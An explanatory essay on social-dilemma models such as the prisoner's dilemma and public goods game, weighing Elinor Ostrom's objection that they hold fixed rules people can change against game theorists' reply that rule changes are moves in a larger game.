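# Do Social-Dilemma Models Understate Agents' Ability to Change the Rules of Their Interaction?

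## What a social-dilemma model holds fixed

A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant does better by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. Fishers who share a fishing ground face one when each gains by catching more but all lose as the stock declines. Economists, political scientists and, more recently, AI researchers analyse such situations with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game is a description of who is choosing, what each can do, and what each receives for every combination of choices. The analyst uses that description to work out what the players would do if each pursued their own goals as well as possible.

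In a social-dilemma model, the analyst sets the terms of the interaction in advance, and the players cannot change them. People in real dilemmas often change the terms by making agreements, fining those who break them and appointing referees. The political economist Elinor Ostrom, who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, objected that the standard models leave this out. Judging her objection requires knowing exactly what such a model fixes.

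### The prisoner's dilemma

The best-known model is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the name and the prison sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both serve token sentences on a lesser charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and confessing counts as defecting.

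Numbers can replace the sentences, with higher numbers for results a player likes better. Game theorists call these numbers payoffs. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents with the same payoffs and explains that cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

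If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so A does not need to predict what B will do or know B's payoffs. An action that is best for a player whatever the others do is a *dominant action*. The table is symmetric, so defecting is dominant for B too. If both players choose their dominant action, each gets 1, although each would have gotten 2 if both had cooperated.

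Mutual defection is also the game's only *equilibrium*, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. A player who switches to cooperating while the other still defects drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can go from 2 to 3 by defecting. Yet moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would be a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Both players would gain, but neither can make the change alone.

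Any payoffs will work if the lone defector gets the most, followed by each player under mutual cooperation, each player under mutual defection, and the lone cooperator. But the payoffs must include everything the players care about, which Tewolde and colleagues regard as fundamental to calling the game a dilemma at all. A suspect who would feel wretched about betraying a friend does not value going free at 3, so the table above does not describe that suspect's situation.

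### Versions with many players

In the *public goods game*, each player holds a sum of money and decides whether to put it into a common pot. The pot grows by a fixed factor, and all the players split it equally, whether they contributed or not. Tewolde and colleagues use three players with one unit each and a factor of 1.5. If all three contribute, the pot of 3 grows to 4.5 and each player gets 1.5. If nobody contributes, each keeps 1. If only two contribute, the pot of 2 grows to 3, so the contributors get 1 each and the third player ends up with 2. Each unit contributed returns only 0.5 to its contributor, whatever the others do, so holding back is the dominant strategy. Whenever the factor is greater than 1 but smaller than the number of players, each contribution benefits the group but leaves the contributor worse off.

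A *common-pool resource* is a resource, such as a fishery, from which users are hard to exclude and where one user's take reduces what is left. A public good like clean air lacks the second property, since one household can enjoy it without leaving less for the neighbours. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) describes a laboratory version that she built with Roy Gardner and James Walker. Eight people divide tokens between a market with a fixed return and a shared pool. If a player puts x tokens into the pool and the whole group puts in X, the player receives the fraction x/X of the pool's total yield. Past a certain point, each further token lowers the yield per token for all eight players but gives the player who added it a larger share. In equilibrium each player puts in 8 tokens, for a total of 64, though the group would earn most with a total of 36. The prediction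 of overuse relies only on equilibrium, because no action is dominant when the best number of tokens for one player depends on how many the others put in.

Group growth affects the two games differently. Ostrom (2009) points out in *Analyzing Collective Action* that new members of a group that funds a public good bring extra resources and take nothing away from the rest. If nothing else changes, new users of a common pool make a good result harder to reach.

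### What the modeller has to specify

A theorist has to specify seven things before predicting anything. The list lightly paraphrases Ostrom's Nobel lecture, and the alterations in the last column are illustrations.

| Element | In the prisoner's dilemma | How participants might alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Two suspects | Admit only people who have signed an agreement |
| Positions | Both are suspects, with the same powers | Create a new post, such as a monitor |
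| Actions | Cooperate or defect | Add an option to walk away |
| Information | Neither sees the other's choice in time to react | Publish what everyone did |
| Outcomes | Any combination of the prison terms on offer | Close part of a fishing ground, so that no catch can empty it |
| How actions lead to outcomes | Each choice takes effect by itself | Start a project only if everyone pledges |
| Payoffs | 0, 1, 2 or 3 | Attach a fine or a reward to an action |

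Ostrom pairs each element with a type of rule. Boundary rules, for example, govern who may enter or leave, and choice rules govern what people in a given position may do. When she and her colleagues reviewed published case studies of fisheries, irrigation systems and other common pools, they counted 27 different boundary rules and 112 choice rules.

One agreement can change several elements at once. *Reflections on the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) describes a case, taken from the work of Fikret Berkes, in which fishers at Alanya, Turkey, drew lots for named fishing sites and then moved along by one site each day. The lottery limited where each boat could fish. It also improved information without extra effort, because whoever had the right to a good site would arrive early and see anyone who tried to take it.

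Even a small change to the rules can overturn the prediction. If the three-player public goods game refunds everyone's money unless all three contribute, a player whose partners both contribute gets 1.5 by joining them and 1 by holding back. If either partner holds back, the player gets 1 either way. Contributing is therefore never worse than holding back and is sometimes better. The refund rule changes only how the players' separate choices combine into a result, leaving the multiplier on the pot and the players' preferences as they were.

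Other changes to the game achieve less. If the two suspects can also walk away for a payoff of 1.5, defecting is no longer dominant, because walking away is the better reply to a defector. But both then walk away, which is better for them than mutual defection but worse than the 2 each they would get by cooperating. Letting them choose in turn does not help at all, because whoever goes second gets 3 by defecting against a cooperator, and whoever goes first expects this and so defects too. In standard theory, talking does not help either. As *Reflections on the Commons* explains, theorists treat a spoken promise as non-binding unless the game includes a way to enforce it, and a non-binding promise does not change any of the payoffs.

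In almost all formal models of social dilemmas, Ostrom notes, everyone knows the structure of the game and takes it as fixed from outside, the players choose independently and at the same time, and no outside authority enforces agreements. If people play such a game once, the theory predicts no cooperation.

### A fine, and who sets it

Changing the payoffs is the easiest case to follow in detail. Suppose that anyone who defects in the prisoner's dilemma must pay a fine of f. Against a cooperator, defecting now yields 3 − f and cooperating yields 2. Against a defector, defecting yields 1 − f and cooperating yields 0. Cooperation wins both comparisons as soon as f is greater than 1, which is what a player gains by defecting in the original table. With a fine of 1.5 the game looks like this:

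| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

Cooperation is now dominant, so both players get 2 and neither pays the fine. A fine of 0.5 would be worse than none, because both players would still defect and each would get 0.5 instead of 1.

All this assumes that the fine falls on the right people. *Reflections on the Commons* describes two herders on a shared meadow and an authority that fines defectors 2 but sometimes lets a defector off and sometimes fines a cooperator. Each herder, like each suspect, gains 1 by defecting whatever the other does. If the authority fines defectors with probability y and cooperators with probability x, defecting raises a herder's expected fine by 2(y − x), and cooperation is dominant only if that increase exceeds 1. An authority that judges both kinds of herder equally well must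 therefore be right more than 75 per cent of the time. If it is right 70 per cent of the time, the increase is only 0.8, so the herders go on overgrazing and pay fines as well. Each ends up with −1.4 on average, compared with 0 if there were no authority.

This arithmetic is the same whether an outsider imposed the fine or the players agreed to it themselves. *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980), a review of psychological research, found that proposed solutions to the problem of cooperation ranged from dictatorship to "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon". A dictator and a village meeting could easily set the same penalty, but the two cases need different models. If an outsider sets the fine, the modeller replaces one payoff table with another. The players still have two actions each, and the model leaves out the cost of running the authority.

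If the players set the fine themselves, the model needs moves for proposing it, accepting or refusing it, and paying for enforcement. The herders in Ostrom's chapter get these moves in a later game. They negotiate before any animal reaches the meadow, an agreement takes effect only if both accept it, and they split the cost of an enforcer. Each gains 10 units from cooperation, so the agreement benefits both if each one's share of the cost is below 10. A herder who refuses the terms is no worse off than under mutual defection.

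### Playing differently and changing the game

Cooperation can also arise without any change to the rules. Suppose the two players meet repeatedly, with probability δ of another round after each one. Each cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round, a strategy called grim trigger. A player who defects first gains 1 immediately, by getting 3 instead of 2, and loses 1 in every later round, by getting 1 instead of 2. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), which is at least 1 when δ is at least one half. In that case neither player gains by defecting first, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the repeated game.

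The table in each round is the same as before, and a lone defector still collects 3. The players have found a better way to play the game they were given, without fining anyone or binding themselves to anything. Their cooperation is also fragile. Constant mutual defection remains an equilibrium, and if both players know which round will be the last, then by the standard argument they will never cooperate. They will defect in the last round, so they have nothing to protect in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

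Whether repetition counts as changing the game depends on the starting point. Tewolde and colleagues start from a single round and therefore class repetition as a modification, alongside binding contracts and mediators who act on the players' behalf. For someone studying two neighbours who will share a well for thirty years, repeated meetings are part of the situation from the outset. Both usages are reasonable, but the modeller has to specify the original game. The *base game* is that original model, with its players, actions, information and payoffs held fixed. A *rule change* is any alteration by the participants of who plays, what they can do, what they know or what they receive. Two strangers therefore make a rule change if they sign up for thirty years of dealings to give each other a reason to behave, whereas the neighbours do not make one by cooperating because they will meet again.

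An *enlarged game* is a model that includes both the base game and the moves by which participants can alter it. For example, suppose A and B first vote on whether to have a fine of 1.5. The fine takes effect only if both vote yes, and administering it costs each of them c. They then play the prisoner's dilemma, with or without the fine. Working backwards, they can expect 2 − c each if the fine passes and 1 each if it fails, so when c is below 1, voting yes can only help. For the same two people with the same preferences, an analyst who modeled only the second stage, without the fine, would predict 1 each, while one who modeled both stages could predict 2 − c each, which is nearly 2 when c is small.

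Which analyst is closer to the truth depends on whether A and B really have a stage one in which they can meet, agree on a fine, pay for it and enforce it. Do standard social-dilemma models, by starting at stage two, understate how far people and AI agents can change the rules they act under? Where they do, does the fault lie in the models or in how people use them?

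## Ostrom's objection to the standard models

Ostrom set out her objection most fully in *Governing the Commons* (1990), and she directed much of it at a well-known argument by the ecologist Garrett Hardin. In a 1968 article in *Science*, Hardin asked readers to picture a pasture open to all. As Ostrom retells it in her first chapter, *Reflections on the Commons*, each herder gets the whole benefit of any animal he adds, while the damage from overgrazing comes later and falls on everyone. Suppose an extra cow earns its owner 1 and does damage worth 2, spread evenly over ten herders. The owner's share of the damage is 0.2, so he gains 0.8 by adding the cow, although the group loses 1. Every other herder has the same incentive. Hardin concluded that the arrangement "compels him to increase his herd without limit", and he called the result the tragedy of the commons.

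Scholars often recast this story as a prisoner's dilemma. Ostrom does so with the same two herders who faced the error-prone authority. The meadow can feed a certain number of animals for a season. If each herder grazes half that number, each earns 10. If both graze as many as they can sell, each earns 0. If only one keeps to his half, he earns −1 and the other earns 11.

Analysts applied Hardin's picture to famine in the Sahel, acid rain, urban crime and overspending by the US Congress, and drew two opposite policies from it. One camp wanted central governments to take control of shared resources, and the other wanted governments to divide the resources into private property. Each presented its remedy as the "only way". Ostrom pointed out that they could not both be right. She also noticed that both camps agreed that the users could not help themselves, so any change in the rules had to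 come from outside.

Ostrom called the models extremely useful for explaining how rational people can produce results that none of them wants. But she argued that they become dangerous when used as metaphors for policy. A modeller holds the constraints fixed for analysis, and a policy adviser then takes them "on faith as being fixed in empirical settings" unless an outside authority changes them. Fishers who meet in the same coffeehouse can often change their situation, unlike the suspects in the prisoner's dilemma, whom the district attorney has locked up.

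In her Nobel lecture, Ostrom quotes a related complaint that the economist Robert Sugden made in 1986. Sugden wrote that most modern economic theory describes the world from the viewpoint of a single government, which stands ready, like the cavalry in a Western, to ride to the rescue when markets fail. Private individuals are "credited with little or no ability to solve collective problems among themselves". Sugden was criticizing much more than social-dilemma models, but his complaint fits the advice that people drew from Hardin. That advice allowed for rule changes, but only by the government, which it assumed had the knowledge and the will to make them well.

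### Three presumptions

In the book's second chapter, *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, Ostrom names three presumptions behind much of the work on collective action: that every collective-action problem is a prisoner's dilemma, that one level of analysis is enough, and that analysts can ignore transaction costs, the costs of reaching and enforcing agreements.

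She grants that a pasture or fishery open to anyone often has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. When only a known group may use it, she says, no action is dominant, although people who act separately will still overinvest. Other situations have different structures. In an *assurance game*, a player does best by cooperating if the other player does too. Lowering the lone defector's payoff in the suspects' table from 3 to 1.5 produces such a game. Neither player would then gain by abandoning mutual cooperation, though mutual defection remains an equilibrium. In *chicken*, each player would rather do a job alone than see nobody do it. Two farmers who depend on the same broken canal gate might be in this position, each waiting for the other to repair it. At Alanya, where the fishers drew lots for sites, too many boats wanted the same good spots. Ostrom and Roy Gardner modelled that as an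 "assignment" game, a problem of settling who goes where.

Which game people are playing affects what would help them cooperate. Players in an assurance game may need only a reason to trust each other, but players in a one-off prisoner's dilemma need something that changes their payoffs or options.

Choosing the wrong base game is a different mistake from overlooking people's ability to change it. Lewis and Petersen (2023), in *Elinor Ostrom on choice, collective action and rationality*, explain that for Ostrom the users' own rules turn something like a prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game. They also mention Daniel Cole and Peter Grossman's 2010 suggestion that the herders faced an assurance game from the start, because nothing prevents herders from talking to each other. If Cole and Grossman are right, herders who restrain themselves have found the better equilibrium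 of the game they were already in, rather than changing the rules as Ostrom holds. A well-kept meadow is consistent with both accounts, so to choose between them an observer would need to know what a herder could have gained by cheating before the group had any rules.

### Levels of choice

Ostrom distinguishes three levels of choice in her second chapter. At the *operational* level, farmers on an irrigation canal decide when to take water and whether to watch for neighbours who take it out of turn. At the *collective-choice* level, they decide what the turns will be, perhaps at a meeting of their association or over coffee. At the *constitutional* level, they settle who makes such decisions and how, for example whether the association's governing body should have five or nine members. A standard social-dilemma model covers only the operational level.

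Ostrom accepts that an analyst must hold something fixed. To study how farmers choose their turns, the analyst must take the procedure for choosing them as given, or "the structure of the problem would unravel". But the farmers themselves move between levels, as sports leagues do when they play a season under one set of rules and then consider changing them for the next. Deeper rules are usually harder to change, which gives people something stable to plan around. Some people cannot change levels. If only officials in the capital may alter the water turns, the farmers live in what Ostrom calls a "single-tier world", and a model with fixed rules describes them well.

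Ostrom (2005), in *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, writes that there is no theoretical justification for stopping at three levels of rules, and she allows for a further level beneath the constitutional one. This gives game theorists an obvious reply, since they can treat the choice of rules at any level as a move in a larger game.

Leaving out transaction costs makes a solution from outside look cheap. The adviser assumes that the rules are already worked out and that an agency can enforce them at almost no cost. Ostrom argues that at Alanya, officials would have had to assign full-time staff to fish the area for an extended period before they could draw up a workable map of sites. Even the fishers, who already knew the water, needed more than a decade of trial and error to do so.

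But self-government looks harder too once the effort it takes is counted. Somebody has to work out the rules, and everyone benefits, including those who did none of the work. Ostrom admitted in 1990 that there was no coherent theory of why some groups overcome this problem and others do not. She had identified something the models left out, but she could not yet say when people would succeed in changing their rules.

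### An empirical question

The published version of the Nobel lecture (2010) states the objection most compactly. Ostrom says analysts had used the classic models to portray people in social dilemmas as always trapped and unable to change the structure of the dilemma themselves. Whether people have that ability is "an empirical condition that varies from situation to situation". Investigators deliberately keep suspects apart, but the users of a shared resource face no such restriction.

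If Ostrom is right, an analyst has to check whether the particular people involved can meet, decide on rules and enforce them. The analyst cannot infer from a payoff table that they have no way out, or from their common interest that they will find one.

Comparing many such cases requires a vocabulary for what people change. Ostrom provides one by dividing rules into seven types, one for each element of a game. The examples below come from *Understanding Institutional Diversity*. Many have nothing to do with natural resources, because she meant the scheme to cover any organised situation.

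| Type of rule | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Which roles exist and how many people fill them | A jury has a set number of jurors, often twelve |
| Boundary | Who may enter or leave a role | A New York taxi must display a medallion bought from the city |
| Choice | What a person in a role must, may or must not do | A social worker may approve food stamps only for families below a set income |
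| Aggregation | How separate decisions combine | A safe-deposit box opens only with both the bank's key and the owner's |
| Information | Who may tell whom what | A witness in court may not refer to hearsay |
| Payoff | Which rewards and penalties follow | A fine starts low and rises for repeat offenders |
| Scope | Which results people may or must bring about | A regulator sets a level of performance and lets firms choose how to reach it |

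The scheme is useful for breaking down advice such as "create private property", which involves more than the single change it suggests. Ostrom and her co-author Sue Crawford show how much with a small example, the Snatch Game. Two households start with 10 each. If the first offers its goods and the second trades fairly, both end up with 15. If the second grabs the goods instead, it ends up with 20 and the first with 5. Expecting this, the first household offers nothing, and both stay at 10.

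Now suppose the community appoints a judge, who must return stolen goods and confiscate the thief's own. A household that snatches will end up with 0, so it trades and gets 15. Ostrom and Crawford count seven separate rules behind this one improvement, including who may trade, how the community selects the judge, what the judge must do, and the requirement that both sides consent to an exchange. Small differences in wording matter. If the rule permits the judge to punish but doesn't require it, and the judge is the thief's brother, the second household may decide to snatch after all. The example also assumes a reliable judge, but Ostrom and Crawford point out that a real ruler who attracts merchants by promising security may later be tempted to take their goods.

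### What Ostrom did not claim

Ostrom built on game theory rather than rejecting it. She designed her framework so that its parts would match those of a formal game, and in her Nobel lecture she thanks the game theorist Reinhard Selten for many hours of discussion about those parts in the early 1980s. Her colleagues used the framework to build formal models and derive testable conclusions. She thought the more complex field settings had too many variables for a formal game, so there she used the same list of parts to collect comparable data.

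She also accepted the pessimistic prediction where its assumptions hold. The lecture repeats a conclusion she published with Gardner and James Walker in 1994. They found that when people who share a resource do not know one another and cannot communicate effectively, and so cannot develop agreements or sanctions, the overall predictions of models with rational, self-interested players "receive substantial support". Her laboratory experiments with isolated, anonymous participants were also consistent with these predictions.

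In *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, Ostrom also denies that resource users left alone will always, "or even most frequently", take on the difficult task of experimenting with rules. *Reflections on the Commons* offers several possible reasons why groups fail. People may have no way to talk or build trust. Powerful members may profit from the present arrangement and block reform. Outside authorities may forbid changes, or events may move too fast for a group to adapt. *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, the later work, adds that when users do make rules, local elites can turn them to their own advantage.

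Ostrom thought some dilemmas should be left unsolved. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the prosecutor obeys the law and lets the suspects see a lawyer, an outcome that is inefficient for them is probably efficient for society. Commercial cooperation can also harm outsiders. Fishers who agree to limit their catch might be protecting the stock, or they might be running a cartel to raise the price of fish. In *Governing the Commons*, she considered only users who had no such power over the market and did not significantly affect the environment of people elsewhere.

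### Disputes over her view of rationality

Lewis and Petersen collect several incompatible readings of how far Ostrom departed from the standard picture of a rational player. Lara says Ostrom saw people as optimising whatever values matter to them. Deirdre McCloskey credits her with leaving utility maximisation behind. Vlad Tarko holds that she always wanted to improve rational-choice theory, not replace it.

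Lewis and Petersen's own answer depends on the level of choice. They argue that when people act under settled rules, Ostrom keeps the maximising player but counts more things towards the payoffs. She adds a delta parameter for the pride of keeping a norm or the guilt of breaking one. In the suspects' table, guilt worth more than 1 would make cooperation dominant, just as a fine above 1 would. When people choose the rules themselves, however, she thinks maximising is impossible, because nobody could work through all the combinations. The 27 boundary rules and 112 choice rules in her case studies allow 3,024 pairings, before counting the other five types of rule. So people experiment, learn from other groups and settle for rules that work well enough.

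Two thinkers close to her went further. The economist Amartya Sen argued that members of a group can ask what "we" should do and then keep to the answer, even when each could serve their own goals better by acting differently. Vincent Ostrom, her husband and long-time co-author, saw rule-making as a kind of covenant, an open-ended moral commitment that calculations of utility cannot capture. Elinor Ostrom cited Sen with approval and sometimes wrote in similar terms, but Lewis and Petersen judge that most of her writing treats people as pursuing their own goals, broadly understood. They concede that the difference may matter little for explaining how groups fare.

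It matters more for deciding what the standard models get wrong. If guilt or loyalty keeps herders honest, the modeller has written down the wrong payoffs, and the herders may never have changed a rule. If they arrive at their rules by trial and error, a model with an added rule-making stage may still not predict what they will do. Modellers usually solve such a model by working backwards from the last move, which assumes the herders can do calculations that Ostrom thought nobody could do.

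## Whether a rule change is just a move in a larger game

Game theorists can answer Ostrom's objection by treating rule changes as moves in a larger game. If two herders can sign an agreement or hire a guard, then signing and hiring are actions, and a table that lists only "restrain" and "overgraze" leaves them out. The mathematics of the prisoner's dilemma is still correct, but the analyst has applied it to herders whose situation it doesn't describe.

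Naked Capitalism's *Elinor Ostrom on the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) quotes Ostrom's complaint that analysts assume the momentum for change must come from outside the situation. A game theorist who treats a rule change as a move in a larger game can agree that this is a bad assumption about fishers and still deny that anything is wrong with the theory.

### The game nobody can change

In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Ken Binmore (2007) explains that economists infer preferences from choices. If A's payoff against a cooperator is 3 for defecting and 2 for cooperating, then A would defect if A knew B would cooperate. Someone who would keep an agreement in that position does not have those payoffs. Once the payoffs are right, it is trivial that A defects, and Binmore finds this no more paradoxical than strong swimmers drowning with their feet in concrete. He thinks a generation of scholars went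 wrong by treating the Prisoner's Dilemma as the essence of human cooperation, when it stacks the odds against cooperation as heavily as possible. He and Ostrom agree up to this point.

Binmore and Ostrom differ over what a rule is. Binmore calls the whole of human interaction the "game of life", and nobody can break its rules. People do break laws, so laws are not among those rules. Police officers and judges are players too, and in the long run they will do their duty only if they have an incentive to. On this account, what Ostrom calls changing the rules is a move from one equilibrium of the game of life to another.

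Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016), in *Laws and Authority*, apply the same argument to the two suspects. If both confess, they spend longer in prison only because a judge orders it, jailers lock the door, and voters leave the judge in office. The table omits these people, but its numbers depend on how they are expected to behave. A model that included them and everyone else would be a single universal game, and nothing could change it. Even buying weapons or recruiting allies would not change the game, because players could always have done those things.

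If a law does not change what people can do, what results from their actions, what they know or how they value the results, the game has the same Nash equilibria with or without the law. Mailath and colleagues imagine a law that makes everyone pay 12.27 per cent of their income in tax. If taxpayers, judges and jailers all act as the law requires and none would gain by doing otherwise, the same conduct would be an equilibrium even if no legislature had passed the law. They also give real cases in which conduct did not match the law in force. Connecticut banned contraceptives for many years while shops sold them openly. When the United States took California, Mexican law ceased to apply there, but people went on applying it for a long time. The claim depends on setting guilt aside, since Mailath and colleagues accept that a law may change the payoffs by making people feel worse about an act.

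If laws do not change the game, they must work by changing what people expect of one another. This is the theme of the economist Kaushik Basu's book *The Republic of Beliefs*. Suppose a village guard fines overgrazers only while the villagers pay him, and they pay him only while he does so. If they expect to go on living together and care enough about the future, there is an equilibrium in which everyone pays, the guard watches and nobody overgrazes. There is another in which nobody pays, the guard stays at home and everybody overgrazes. A vote to have a fine gives no one a new power. It could work by leading the villagers to expect the first equilibrium, but it has no effect if they don't believe it. Dasgupta and Radoniqi (2021), in *Republic of Beliefs*, tested Basu's idea in an experiment that manipulated what participants believed about the legal environment. They concluded that introducing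 an anti-corruption law is not enough by itself to move a country to the equilibrium the lawmakers want.

This defence protects the theorem but doesn't support the pessimists. People in the game of life meet repeatedly, so the *folk theorem* applies, which several game theorists found independently in the early 1950s. It says that when players are patient, expect to keep meeting and can easily observe one another, any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others can force on them. In the suspects' table that payoff is 1, since a player can always defect. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, so it can be an equilibrium. An analyst who accepts Binmore's account therefore has no grounds for telling a village of fishers that they are trapped.

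### Rules or equilibria

This dispute reflects two traditions in the study of institutions. The economist Douglass North defined institutions as the rules of the game, the constraints that people devise for themselves, and Ostrom worked in the same tradition. Others, including Randall Calvert and Avner Greif, identify an institution with settled behaviour. Muthoo and Shepsle (2017) explain in *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change* that Calvert uses the word as a label for regular behaviour that is optimal for people in some underlying environment. Hingl and Shera (2025), in *Ideas, institutions, and incompleteness*, illustrate the difference with a hungry person who leaves a neighbour's sandwich alone. In North's tradition, property rights constrain that person, whereas in Greif's, the person and everyone else who could take the sandwich fear a credible punishment.

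Hindriks and Guala (2014) argue in *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* that neither rules nor equilibria are enough on their own to explain institutions. A French law of 1799 forbade women to wear trousers, and ministers were still proposing to repeal it in 2010, though nobody had tried to enforce it for a long time. On many American highways with a limit of 65 miles per hour, the police let people drive at up to about 75. Someone who knew only the written rules would wrongly predict how people behave in both cases. Equilibria alone are also not enough. Males of the butterfly *Pararge aegeria* fight briefly over patches of sunlight, and the one that was there first nearly always keeps the patch. This is an equilibrium, but unlike people, the butterflies cannot adopt a different one.

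Hindriks and Guala therefore define institutions as rules in equilibrium, where a rule is a symbolic description that people use to coordinate on the equilibrium it describes. In their main example, two people each decide whether to use a piece of land. If both use it, they fight and get 0 each. If only one does, the user gets 2 and the other gets 1. If neither does, each gets 1. If they have no way of settling who should give way, the only equilibrium in which they behave alike is for each to use the land at random half the time, which gives each an average of 1. If they both follow the rule that whoever arrives first may use the land, and each is first half the time, each averages 1.5. A latecomer who broke the rule would get 0 instead of 1.

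The two people can take the same physical actions as before, so Binmore could fairly say they are playing the same game. But an analyst who left the order of arrival out of the model would expect 1 each and be wrong by half a unit. No such rule would help in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is best whatever signal the players see, which leaves only one equilibrium for a rule to select.

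Binmore (2015), in *Institutions, rules and equilibria*, replied that the equilibrium view is the fundamental one and that Nash equilibrium is the right kind. Masahiko Aoki (2015), in *Why is the equilibrium notion essential for a unified institutional theory?*, supported the attempt to unite the two views and described both classical game theory and the rules view as incomplete. Which of them is right makes little difference to a forecast when a rule is already in force. It matters more when people are still looking for a rule, because a list of equilibria does not explain how anyone comes to think of one.

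### Where the larger game stops

Mailath and colleagues admit that the universal game is too complicated to analyse usefully. Applied researchers model a few players and take everyone else's behaviour as given. Their choice of which players to include can decide the answer.

In 1890 the Democratic minority in the US House of Representatives was blocking business by sitting in the chamber but refusing to answer to their names, so that too few members were recorded as present for a vote. Speaker Thomas Reed told the clerk to count them anyway. The House's rules gave him no such power, but the majority supported him, and several weeks later the House changed its rules to allow this. An analyst who modelled the game using only the old rules would have predicted more obstruction.

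Muthoo and Shepsle use the episode to compare two readings of a formal game. One, associated with John Nash, holds that a game lists everything physically possible, so Reed's way of counting was always among his options. The other, influenced by Robert Aumann, holds that a game lists what the participants perceive as relevant, so Reed had started playing a different game. Neither reading allows for breaking a rule, which is what Reed did. Muthoo and Shepsle suggest treating an institution as a large game tree with some branches pruned. Breaking a rule then means taking a pruned branch, and changing the rules means changing which branches are pruned.

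Treating a rule change as a move in a larger game neatly puts the base game and its surroundings in one model, but it leaves open how large that model should be. If the model includes a vote on a fine, a critic can ask who decided that votes settle the matter. If it includes a constitution, the critic can ask who makes people obey it. Binmore has a good answer to the part of this regress that concerns enforcement. Guards do not need an endless chain of higher guards, because people can police one another in a circle, with each official behaving well because of how the others would respond to bad behaviour. But knowing that such a circle can sustain itself does not tell the modeller which of its members to include.

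People also invent options that no modeller listed. Hingl and Shera mention the Trojans, who may have felt prepared for military tricks in general but were not prepared for a wooden horse. They also describe an 1893 baseball game in which a fielder deliberately failed to make an easy play because that gave his team a bigger advantage. No rule forbade this, but the umpire still called the batting side's player out, ruling that the play violated the spirit of the game. The rules were soon changed to match his decision.

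The Trojan horse was always physically possible, so it was always a move in the larger game, but that would not have helped a Trojan, or a modeller, who gave it no chance of happening. Adding a catch-all move called "something else" is not much better, because the modeller still has to guess its payoff. Hingl and Shera think that people fill the gaps in their rules with shared ideas, such as sportsmanship or justice. They support the point with an analogy to Gödel's incompleteness theorems in mathematics, but the analogy is unnecessary, because any finite rule book will leave out cases its writers did not foresee.

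The problem is real but limited for Ostrom's purposes. Any modeller can list familiar moves such as meeting, fining and hiring a guard, but details such as which fishing sites to name and how to rotate them are much harder to foresee. A modeller may reasonably predict that a group will find some arrangement without being able to say which.

The objection that a large enough game can accommodate any outcome is harder to answer. Abram Demski's *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* (2020) gives an example that fits the suspects' payoffs. Alice cooperates two-thirds of the time and demands that Bob always cooperate, threatening never to cooperate again if he doesn't. She averages 2⅓ and he averages 1⅓. Bob has reason to accept this, because he would get only 1 if she carried out the threat. The same repeated game also has equilibria that pay 2 each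 and 1 each, so an analyst who observes exploitation, mutual cooperation or mutual defection can claim afterwards that the theory allowed for it.

The theory still implies that no lasting arrangement can hold anyone below 1, and that cooperation should fail among people who are impatient or cannot see what the others do. Binmore also thinks that norms of fairness evolved as a way for people to choose among the equilibria. The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Social Theory*, sets a useful standard for such explanations. Anyone who says that an institution exists because it solves a dilemma must show how it could have arisen among people acting for reasons of their own. An analyst who sees a guard in the field and adds one to the model therefore explains very little without also showing why anybody would hire him and keep paying him. Formal models of contracts and mediators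 can meet this standard because they specify the added moves and show who would use them.

### Dilemmas that were something else

The essay builds on Demski's earlier claim that most apparent prisoner's dilemmas are really stag hunts. "Stag hunt" is another name for the assurance game and comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a smaller animal alone. Demski gives four reasons: the people involved will meet again, have reputations, can make enforceable contracts, or know a lot about how the others think. If people create one of these conditions to escape the dilemma, they have changed the rules; otherwise, the analyst wrote down the wrong base game.

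Mutual defection can be hard to escape in a stag hunt too. In Binmore's version, mutual cooperation pays 4 each, mutual defection pays 2 each, and if only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector 3. Suppose both have been defecting and Adam promises Eve that he will cooperate from now on. If she believes him, he gets 4 instead of 0 if he means it, and 3 instead of 2 if he is lying. He would make the promise either way, so Eve learns nothing from it, and they may well keep defecting.

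The essay's main claim is that most apparent prisoner's dilemmas are in practice more like stag hunts in which there are usually several stags and people disagree about which to hunt. For example, two friends may much prefer drinking together to drinking apart, but each has a favourite pub. If both go to Alice's favourite, she gets a payoff of 20 and Bob gets 10, and at his favourite the payoffs are reversed. If they go to different pubs, neither gets more than 2. On this view, most collective-action problems are bargaining problems, because people can usually enforce a solution once they agree on one but have difficulty agreeing.

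One reader of Demski's essay checked the claim against five examples from Wikipedia's article on the prisoner's dilemma. The reader judged that climate negotiations, personal relationships and the nuclear arms race fit the pub game well. Doping in sport fit only when the reader considered negotiations over a testing authority instead of the individual athlete's choice. Advertising did not fit, because of limits on what rival companies may say to each other. Five examples judged by one person are weak evidence for a claim about "most" dilemmas, but advertising is the exception one would expect from Ostrom's argument, because outside rules keep the participants from talking.

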